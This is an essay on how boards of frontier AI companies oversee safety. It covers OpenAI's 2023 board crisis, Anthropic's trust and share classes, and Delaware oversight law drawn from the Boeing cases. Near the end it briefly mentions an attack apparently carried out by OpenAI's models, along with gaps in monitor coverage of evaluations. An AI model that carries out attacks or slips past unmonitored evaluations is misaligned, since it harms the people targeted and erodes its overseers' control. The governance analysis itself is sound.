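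The definition counts committee seats, so it doesn't measure how many hours directors work or how many difficult questions they ask. If a company has only four independent directors and needs three members for each of the three committees, at least three of the four must sit on two or more committees, however little they do there. Companies also partly choose how to arrange their committees, and one that is already struggling might assign more directors to monitoring. This is less likely to explain the whole result because the new rules pushed many boards in the same direction at once.

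None of the three committees oversees safety, so the study can't establish what drawbacks a safety committee would have. A company could reduce the strain on directors' time by assigning safety oversight to directors who sit on few other committees.

The effect on the chief executive is harder to avoid. If he becomes wary of experiments that might fail, he could postpone a reckless training run, but he could also cut speculative safety research. A committee could lower that risk by making clear that it won't hold a failed safety experiment against him.

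### How far the results carry over to AI

The studies mostly measure success in money, which is a poor guide to whether a board has protected the public. If a safety committee blocked a lucrative but dangerous release, the public would be better off, but the company's value might fall, and by the monitoring study's standard that would count as a cost of scrutiny. Even the measure of tail risk, which sounds closer to safety, covers only bank shareholders' losses. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, its developer's share price might barely change despite the terrible harm.

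A bank's shareholders bear a large part of its losses, so a board that protects them will often protect other people too. But an AI company's board could protect shareholders well without preventing most of the harm to outsiders.

Frontier AI companies also choose their own boards, as did the companies in the research on expert directors. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its agreements with the two attorneys general fixed some of the safety committee's powers. Researchers could compare its conduct before and after October 2025, but this would be a study of one company, whose models changed greatly over the same period.

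The effect of scrutiny on rare disasters is the hardest to measure. Suppose good scrutiny halves the chance that a company causes a catastrophe, from 1% a year to 0.5%. A researcher would need about 4,700 years of company records with good scrutiny, and another 4,700 without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting those records from the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI graded would take nearly 800 years. The bank study does include a disaster, but all 72 banks went through the same one, and the next could have quite different causes.

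These problems affect the findings about directors' behaviour least, because those findings don't depend on how anyone measures success. Directors usually see one option, rarely vote against it, and have more influence through questions and amendments. Boards of AI companies may differ. Members of OpenAI's committee, for example, may be more willing to refuse approval, because they can halt releases and have a duty to put the mission first. But they face the same social pressure as other directors, so it would be rash to design safeguards that rely on frequent refusals.

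Without waiting for better evidence, a company could use this finding by requiring management to bring the committee at least two workable release plans, with a recommendation and the case against it. The Israeli directors' reluctance to choose between accounting assumptions suggests that options alone won't make a board decisive. Having options would still give directors something to compare and make it harder for staff to leave out a plan that management disliked.

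The bank study gives some reason to expect that a senior, well-paid risk officer and an active committee at an AI company will do more together than either would alone. AI companies could adopt that arrangement cheaply, and it would probably be worth having even if the true effect were only half as large as the study suggests. But the 11% reduction in tail risk can't be used to estimate how much safer an AI company would become. Risk officers at banks had decades of data on loans and share prices, while the head of safety at an AI company may have to assess a capability that no earlier model had.

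The limit on directors' time described in the study of intense monitoring applies almost unchanged to frontier AI companies. The loss of innovation may apply too, but whether it is harmful depends on what the company stops doing. Slower development of dangerous capabilities could benefit the public, unless a less careful competitor developed them first.

Researchers could learn more by studying near misses, which are much more common than disasters. A group of AI companies could agree to randomly choose some of their less dangerous releases for an extra review by the board's safety committee. People who didn't know which releases had received the extra review would then count the serious safety faults that appeared afterwards. Without this precaution, closer review might uncover more faults and make the reviewed models look worse.

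If the extra review cut the share of releases with a serious fault from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 240 releases to have the same 80% chance of detecting the drop. The six companies that signed the White House accord could together reach that number in four or five years if each released models as often as Anthropic did in 2026. The result would apply only to faults common enough to count, and reviews that catch those might still miss the failure that causes a catastrophe.

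## Whether directors can act against management

Directors' questions and extra reviews work as long as the chief executive cooperates. If not, directors need the legal power to overrule the chief executive and enough support to withstand the response. OpenAI's directors had the legal power when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days and most of them lost their seats.

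### Five days in November 2023

Three directors had left OpenAI's non-profit board earlier that year, which reduced it to six. The remaining members were Altman, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the outsiders could therefore remove Altman and Brockman without consulting anyone else.

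On 17 November, they dismissed Altman on a video call, after five to ten minutes' warning. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned the same day, as did OpenAI's director of research. Microsoft, the company's main investor, had received little notice.

By the next day, several investors were pressing for Altman's return. The board agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, then missed the deadline. On 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive two days earlier, planned to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Two other candidates had reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei had refused to discuss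 a merger with Anthropic.

On 20 November, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman for a new AI research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The negotiators reached a deal the next day. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board consisting of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director behind the dismissal who kept his seat. Altman and Brockman gave up their own seats, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

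TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. His dismissal had endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. But money may not have been the staff's only motive. Some presumably thought Altman was a good leader, or feared that OpenAI would collapse. Toner later said that many were afraid of retaliation if they didn't support him.

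### Why the directors dismissed him

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. According to Stokel-Walker, it found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that nobody had released a written report, so the reasoning behind this finding is not public. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this.

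Toner gave her own account in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots. According to The New Yorker, at the board's request, Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

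These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The investigation's finding is evidence against the popular story that directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model, but Toner's complaint didn't depend on any model being dangerous. A board that can't believe what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews has lost both its trust in him and much of its ability to oversee safety, even if every release so far has been harmless.

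### What the episode shows about dismissal

If the directors were right that Altman was not consistently candid with them, dismissing him was probably the only suitable remedy. They could have delayed a release, but that would not have made him more candid about the next one.

The directors prepared very little before dismissing Altman, though. The interim chief executive they appointed wanted him back, and they had given staff and investors almost no information to judge the decision by. They had a reason for secrecy, since Altman could have organised resistance earlier if they had warned him. But he organised it within a weekend anyway, and by then the directors had no allies who could help them.

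No shareholder could vote out the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, but they gave up their seats because the alternative seemed to be a company without employees. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work at a company the directors had no power over, so refusing to resign could have left the public worse protected.

The episode shows much less about whether a board can delay a single release. The revolt worked because almost everyone at OpenAI had a lot to lose. The company was then on track for about $1 billion in annual revenue, so even a delay that wiped out two weeks of revenue would have cost about $40 million, less than 0.05% of its $86 billion valuation. Few employees would resign over that, and it is hard to imagine Microsoft offering to hire them all because of a postponed launch.

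Zico Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back when OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays fits this reasoning. But the directors' position would weaken as a delay grew. Staff and investors might react much as they did in 2023 if a committee blocked a company's main product for a year while competitors took its customers.

A chief executive could also ignore the committee and release the model. In 2023, directors could have done little except dismiss him. OpenAI's directors now have another option, because the company has promised California's attorney general that it will respect the committee's powers, and the attorney general can go to court to enforce that promise. A chief executive would probably be more reluctant to defy the state than to defy four part-time directors.

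### OpenAI's two boards

Since the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. It could in principle replace a company board that ignored its safety concerns, but many of the Foundation directors who would vote on this also sit on the company's board.

Suppose the Foundation had nine directors, seven of whom were also directors of the company. If the other two wanted to replace the company's board because of a reckless decision, they would need at least three of the seven to vote with them. Those three would be voting to remove colleagues, and possibly themselves, over a decision they had helped make. The numbers are invented, but any large overlap creates this difficulty.

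The overlap matters less for a single release, which the safety committee can halt, than for decisions that belong to the full Foundation board, such as whether to replace the company's directors and, presumably, who sits on the committee.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Stokel-Walker puts its stake at 26%, so for every $100 billion the company gains in value, the Foundation has $26 billion more for charitable work. Even a director who owns no shares therefore has a charitable reason to dislike delays, much as Anthropic's founders do. The rule against weighing shareholders' interests on safety questions presumably covers the Foundation's stake too, but nobody can check what a director considered when she voted.

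### How Anthropic divided power

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, chose a different arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes a trust run by experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this would take no more than four years.

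After Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim but that she could imagine the same thing happening at Anthropic. At the time, the trust had elected only one of five directors.

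The founders' 50.1% vote came later. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share and a later one added it. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it had five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit and thezvi describe as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
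| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
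| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It can only elect and remove directors, who have that power. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, says the trust can stop company decisions. A general veto would be hard to reconcile with the prospectus, so Bilanz may be referring to narrower rights, such as the trust's approval of Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

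### The seven seats

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, written under the pseudonym loops (2026), names the directors as of 7 October 2026, under the charter in force before the listing.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors on 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Shareholders in general, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
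| 1 | Preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors | As above | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | The trust, with some doubt about one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Accounts of the prospectus leave it unclear how freely the trust can fill one of its board seats. Stokel-Walker and Bilanz both count four of the seven directors as the trust's, but thezvi, after a close reading, calls one of those four seats "trickier" than the others. The safest assumption is that the trust can freely choose three directors and may face some condition on the fourth.

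One seat makes a large difference on a board of seven. Four directors who owed their seats only to the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three. If the founders had a say over one of those four seats, the other three directors would need to win over either its holder or a director the founders had elected. The founder-elected directors include Amodei himself and his sister, the company's president.

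A vacancy can have the same effect. In October, the board had three directors appointed by the trust and three others. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. Read literally, that provision would have let Amodei cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, though a court might well have objected. The trust could have prevented this by filling its empty seat.

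The founders can also influence who becomes a director. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. The trust can presumably ignore the committee's suggestions when it fills its own seats, but it may find it awkward to appoint someone she opposes.

Once the trust's directors are elected, the founders can't use their 50.1% vote to remove them, so a director who angered management by delaying a release would need only the trust's continued support to stay on the board.

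However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign. If Anthropic's staff were equally angry about a dismissal, they could make the same threat and also join the founders in overruling the trust.

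This could make a crisis less chaotic. A shareholder vote usually takes longer than a weekend, which would give directors time to explain themselves. Employees who have pledged a lot to charity might also side with directors who were trying to prevent a disaster. But these employees would be choosing between the directors and the company's seven founders, and most would probably know the founders much better.

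### How Anthropic's arrangement can change

Public investors can't change this structure on their own. Stokel-Walker writes that any change needs substantial agreement from several parties. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders to turn the trust's share into an ordinary one.

The agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not public, but it presumably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, raised the worry that anyone who read the agreement would conclude that the trust had no real power. Since then the trust has elected several directors, including Narasimhan, whom Anthropic announced in April 2026, so it clearly has some power. It is not publicly known to have used that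 power against the founders' wishes, which would be a much better test.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five individuals was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If so, it might act quickly against a dishonest chief executive but hesitate to act against an honest one who was moving too fast.

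Founder control has no fixed end date but lapses once enough founders have left. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile investor would have to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority. Even if the trust's share passed to someone who didn't care about the mission, directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

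The founders could also lose control of a vote by disagreeing. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but if one left, the remaining six could split three to three. Legal 500 explains that the founders' share would then vote in the same proportions as everyone else's, which would give public investors a say on that question.

### When the chief executive controls the vote

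Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares its share structure with those of Meta and SpaceX. Unlike at Anthropic, the chief executive whom the board is supposed to oversee controls the shareholder vote at Meta and SpaceX.

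If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them with people who would reinstate him. Unlike Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, he wouldn't need a staff revolt or help from Microsoft. Musk could do the same at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Directors of these companies can still ask questions, and a public resignation would embarrass the chief executive, but they can't win a serious dispute with him. A safety committee at either company would depend on his willingness to accept its decisions.

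Courts impose some limits on founders who control a company. Legal 500 reports that opponents went to Delaware's Court of Chancery in late October 2026 to challenge a Meta share restructuring intended to preserve Zuckerberg's control. Cloudflare's founders are in the same court over their attempt to add founder control seven years after the company went public. These disputes are about how founders get or keep their votes, so even if the founders lost, directors would not gain the power to stop a model's deployment.

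### Independence and isolation

Critics of overlapping boards want safety directors to have little connection with the company's commercial side. Directors who have just approved a sales plan may find it hard to question whether the product is safe enough to sell. If they also own shares, they lose money when they delay the product's release.

The outside directors on Anthropic's board have much smaller stakes than its founders. Hastings held 9,410 shares before the listing, Financial Express reports. Those shares would be worth about $780,000 at a price that values a founder's roughly 240 million shares at $20 billion. A charitable fund Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, and Liddell planned to buy about $3 million.

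If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, Hastings would lose about $78,000, which is very little to a billionaire. His fund could lose up to $30 million of charitable money. Liddell would lose about $300,000. He may well be able to ignore that loss, but he is one of two members of the safety and risk committee, and the company could easily have asked both not to buy shares.

The opposing argument is that directors without such connections can become isolated. They hear less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, and may have little influence when they object. If OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 had talked regularly to senior staff and large investors, for example, they would probably have had a better idea of how people would react. A director who has supported the company's growth for years may also persuade more employees that one release has to wait.

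But directors can get much of the information without a second vote or a financial stake. Kolter and Paul Christiano attend the OpenAI company's board meetings as non-voting observers, so they can hear about a commercial plan early without having to approve it. Executives may be more guarded around them, but that seems less dangerous than letting the same people both approve the plan and judge its safety.

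Influence is harder to gain as a board observer. Members of a safety committee could build it by meeting regularly with employees and major investors and explaining in advance what kind of evidence would lead them to delay a release. Staff who had heard this months earlier would be less likely to see a delay as an attack on the company. These meetings could also draw directors closer to the people who want the release, so it would be even more important that the directors hold no shares and don't vote on commercial decisions.

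Directors could prepare for a dismissal in the same way. They could arrange for a capable executive or outsider to take over temporarily, and confirm that this person supported the decision before they announced it. They could write an explanation of their reasons for staff and investors to read the same day, and plan who would call the largest investors. These steps would not guarantee success against a chief executive whom most of the staff supported. But with them, OpenAI's directors would not have had to look for a second replacement within three days, while their first was trying to bring back the chief executive they had dismissed.

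## What directors can be held liable for

Directors who act can face resistance from investors, employees and a powerful chief executive. Courts can hold directors liable for failing to act, but they seldom do. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated.

Delaware directors owe their company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own.

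### Approving and overseeing

A vote to release a model falls under the business judgment rule. If directors decide in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, a court presumes that they acted properly and doesn't ask whether it would have made the same choice. Judges explain that after a loss, they can rarely tell whether directors weighed a risk badly or were unlucky. Directors who study a sound safety report before approving a release would normally not be liable, even if the release goes terribly wrong.

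Directors who barely glance at the report are more exposed to liability, at least in theory, because gross negligence breaches the duty of care. But in Delaware company law, gross negligence means something close to recklessness, and most large companies have charters that free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care.

The duty of oversight covers what directors miss or ignore between votes. Delaware's Court of Chancery set it out in the Caremark case of 1996, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in Stone v. Ritter (2006) that directors can breach it in two ways:

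- They make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so don't learn of problems that need their attention.

Courts treat either failure as disloyalty, because a director who knowingly neglects her responsibilities is not acting in good faith. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors can therefore face an oversight claim for damages even if the company's charter protects them from duty-of-care claims.

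In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty of oversight to the board of an ice cream maker after three customers died from listeria in its products. Food safety was "mission critical" for the company, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The complaint alleged that the directors had left food safety to management.

### Why shareholders seldom win

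The judge in Caremark called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show that directors knew they were neglecting their duties, since carelessness is not enough. They also have to connect the warnings directors ignored to the harm that followed.

Before suing directors, shareholders normally have to ask the board to bring the claim, because it belongs to the company. They can skip this step only if their complaint shows in detail that most of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially, for example because those directors would probably be liable themselves. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that shareholders writing such a complaint have to rely on company records they have a right to inspect, and can't yet demand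 wider evidence.

Even oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss rarely end in a judgment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so. The parties settled before the judge ruled.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The best-known recent claim followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

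Zurn (2021) allowed most of the claim against the directors in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* to proceed. At that stage a judge has to accept a complaint's specific allegations as true, so the account below consists of allegations that were never tested at trial.

According to the complaint, the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, when Boeing was losing ground to Airbus. Three people who were present recalled that directors asked about engines, schedules and contract penalties, but not whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe. The board then let the chief executive settle the final specifications and build the plane without coming back for approval. In the terms used for AI companies, the directors approved a strategy without testing its most important assumption.

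Zurn compared the board's later conduct with the failings in Marchand.

| What the ice cream maker's board allegedly lacked | What the complaint alleged about Boeing |
|---|---|
| A committee responsible for food safety | None of the board's five committees had airplane safety in its charter |
| A process that made management report on safety | The chief executive's monthly reports left out safety figures until after the second crash |
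| A schedule for discussing safety | The board often met without mentioning it |
| Warnings that had reached management | Staff complaints stopped with managers, and the internal group that reviewed them had no link to the board |
| Bad news as well as good | The chief executive told directors that the fleet was safe and that critical press reports were false |

The complaint's allegations about the months between the crashes were even more damaging. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, didn't write to the directors until a week after the first crash, and his half-page email didn't mention MCAS. The directors' first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional, and nobody kept minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, 13 days before the second crash, the directors decided to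 put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate.

The directors did not discuss grounding the aircraft until after the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had grounded it. Two days later, one director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He added that the board should announce this carefully, so that nobody would think it had lost confidence in management.

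Boeing's lawyers replied that directors had followed the FAA's certification of the plane, toured factories and seen presentations that called safety an "enduring value". Zurn was not persuaded because, on the facts alleged, the directors had followed certification mainly to keep track of production and revenue, and complying with a regulator's rules did not amount to a system for telling the board about safety. She stressed that the steps listed in Marchand were not compulsory. Boards have wide discretion over how they monitor, but they must make an effort to do it.

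Zurn found that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the board had allegedly set up no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored red flags after it and before the second. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a separate claim about Muilenburg's retirement pay.

In November 2021, the two sides settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to keep an independent safety committee on its board, to appoint at least three directors with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and to separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

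### The door plug

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off another Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair other parts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the whole case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026.

By then the board had begun discussing airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with problems that management had reported to the board, and used those reports as evidence against the directors. Zurn refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. A warning counts as a red flag only if it makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and if it concerns something similar to what later goes wrong.

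Her treatment of one persistent problem shows how much room this leaves directors. Boeing workers sometimes certified a manufacturing step incorrectly. In 2023, management told directors that its efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because management was still looking for causes and retraining staff. Serious faults persisted even though directors had received plenty of information and made a real effort. After the accident, an FAA audit alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier.

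Shareholders also could not use Boeing's production targets as evidence of bad faith. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety. The decision will likely narrow directors' and officers' potential Caremark liability (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), though it may also be a fairly ordinary application of a standard that was already very hard to meet.

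### A lawful but reckless release

Suppose directors learn that a new model could help criminals break into hospitals, and they approve its release because they expect it to be profitable. If no law forbids the release, shareholders would struggle to show a breach of the duty of oversight.

Shareholders in In re Citigroup (2009) tried to hold the bank's directors liable for its losses on risky mortgages. The court thought that monitoring business risk was fundamentally different from monitoring compliance with the law. If directors were liable for misjudging business risks, judges would have to review ordinary commercial decisions in hindsight.

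Bingle, a 2022 decision about a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, is closer to AI. The court treated how much effort a company puts into preventing outsiders from committing crimes against it as a business decision, unless a statute or regulation requires something specific. Directors could make a similar argument about how much to spend on stopping criminals from misusing a model.

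The judge in Bingle could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for bad faith over business risk, though no Delaware court had yet found one. The decisions that Zurn cites define red flags differently. Some require signs of an obvious legal violation, while others would accept clear signs that the company was heading for disaster in some other way. Under the wider definition, directors who ignored strong evidence of an approaching catastrophe might be liable even if the release was lawful.

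But the suit would concern the company's losses. If the attacks cost hospitals $10 billion and the developer $50 million, shareholders would be suing over the $50 million. The duty of oversight therefore gives directors little reason to consider the harm to the public.

### How AI laws change directors' duties

Directors may choose a risky course, but they may not knowingly break the law, even if doing so would be profitable, so a statute can take a safety decision out of their discretion. In the Massey Energy case (2011), shareholders alleged that the mining company's chief executive had knowingly flouted safety laws to cut costs and that the board had let him. The court thought it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith.

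California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) could increase directors' exposure to liability because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a framework requires every model to pass a cybersecurity evaluation before release, a company that skips the evaluation may now be breaking the law as well as its own promise. Directors who knowingly approved the release would then lose much of their protection from liability.

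The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on safety rules and incident reporting when it takes effect. A director who learns that staff failed to make a required incident report can't treat the omission as a commercial choice.

California requires companies to share whistleblower reports with directors each quarter, and these reports could be especially important in deciding directors' liability. If a whistleblower reports that staff skipped a compulsory evaluation, the warning will be in the board's papers, and directors will find it hard to claim they didn't know. They would still have a good defence if they investigated and tried to fix the problem, even if they failed.

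In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) expect that courts may extend the duty of oversight to AI, particularly where it is mission critical. Model safety is surely mission critical for a frontier AI company. They also expect the business judgment rule to protect most strategic decisions about AI, so the pace of development and the size of computing contracts will probably stay within directors' discretion.

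One weakness of these laws is that they rely partly on rules the companies write themselves, many of which were already vague in 2025. A lawyer worried about liability might advise a company to make its rules vaguer, or to rewrite a demanding commitment before it becomes inconvenient. Regulators could limit both problems by setting minimum standards.

### What public benefit status changes

The public benefit status of Anthropic and of OpenAI's for-profit company mainly protects cautious directors. If they delay a lucrative model for safety reasons, shareholders can't easily accuse them of neglecting the company's value, because the law requires directors to weigh other interests too.

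Delaware's public benefit corporation statute protects directors who take risks. It treats an informed and disinterested decision about balancing profit with other interests much as the business judgment rule treats other decisions. A board could put heavy weight on the benefits of an early release, such as better medical research, and a court would be reluctant to disagree.

At a public benefit corporation, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance shareholder and public interests properly; members of the public can't. To bring an ordinary oversight claim, a shareholder must generally have owned shares when the alleged failure occurred. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at its listing in November 2026 could therefore challenge later failures but not earlier ones.

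OpenAI's for-profit company has shareholders who could bring a claim against its directors. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general who secured its safety committee's powers are the most likely to act against its directors. People harmed by a model might be able to sue the company that made it, but directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, which is why the money from the 2021 Boeing settlement went to Boeing and not to the families of people who died.

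### Claims over AI so far

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk.

Some shareholders have sued directors over copyright. On 24 April 2026, one sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors, after writers and others accused the company of infringing their copyrights (The D&O Diary, 2026). On 30 June, another sued 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers, alleging that they knowingly allowed the company to infringe copyright in developing AI and hid problems with Copilot, its AI assistant (The D&O Diary, 2026).

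The two suits suggest how a safety claim against directors might begin: someone sues the company or a regulator fines it, and then a shareholder accuses the board of having allowed the problem. Neither suit concerns a dangerous model, however, and filing a complaint does not prove its allegations.

Shareholders would probably find it hard to win an oversight claim over the Hugging Face attack on the facts OpenAI has made public. OpenAI already had a safety committee that received briefings, so shareholders couldn't easily argue that there was no oversight system at all. To argue that directors ignored a warning, they would have to show that the directors received one, and nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

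If OpenAI's models carried out a second attack of the same kind, its directors would be more exposed to liability, because they now know about the first and know that some of the company's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to it. Bafus and colleagues argue that directors who rely on AI to detect risks may have to act on evidence that the AI is missing them. OpenAI's directors would be wise to ask whether the monitors now cover every evaluation, and to keep a record of the answer.

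### Real testing or a paper record

Lawyers commenting on both Boeing decisions stressed the importance of documenting board oversight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) suggested that, for litigation, the documentation might be even more important than the oversight itself. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record their response to risks as it happens. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing's directors in the 2026 case, also emphasise detailed records in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*.

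This advice makes sense because shareholders have to build their complaint largely from the company's records. Depending on how well the minutes are kept, they could make directors who asked excellent questions look negligent, or make directors look more careful than they were.

Courts can distinguish a working oversight system from documents that only mention safety. Boeing's board presentations mentioned safety, but that was not enough in 2021, because the board's agendas and minutes gave little sign that directors had examined it. The records in the 2026 case described actions, which are harder to fake. For example, the safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident, and the board had earlier authorised a $100 million investment in a struggling supplier.

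Courts are less able, or less willing, to tell good testing from mediocre testing. In the invented example of the cyberattack evaluation, the board that approved the release after the first result would be well protected, because that result was within the company's limit and nobody had hidden anything. The board that ordered a second evaluation learned that the true figure was probably above the limit. If its directors had still released the model to everyone, and the law required the company to follow its framework, they would have been in more legal danger than the directors who relied on the first result.

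A cynical lawyer might therefore advise a board not to order the second evaluation. The 2026 Boeing decision weakens the case for that advice, because directors who look for problems and respond in good faith can expect a court to count this in their favour. But they would get little extra legal protection from looking harder than the first board did.

A company could write into its framework that any result close to the limit requires a second evaluation. A Californian developer that skipped this evaluation would then risk breaking the law, so its directors would have a legal reason to make sure it took place.
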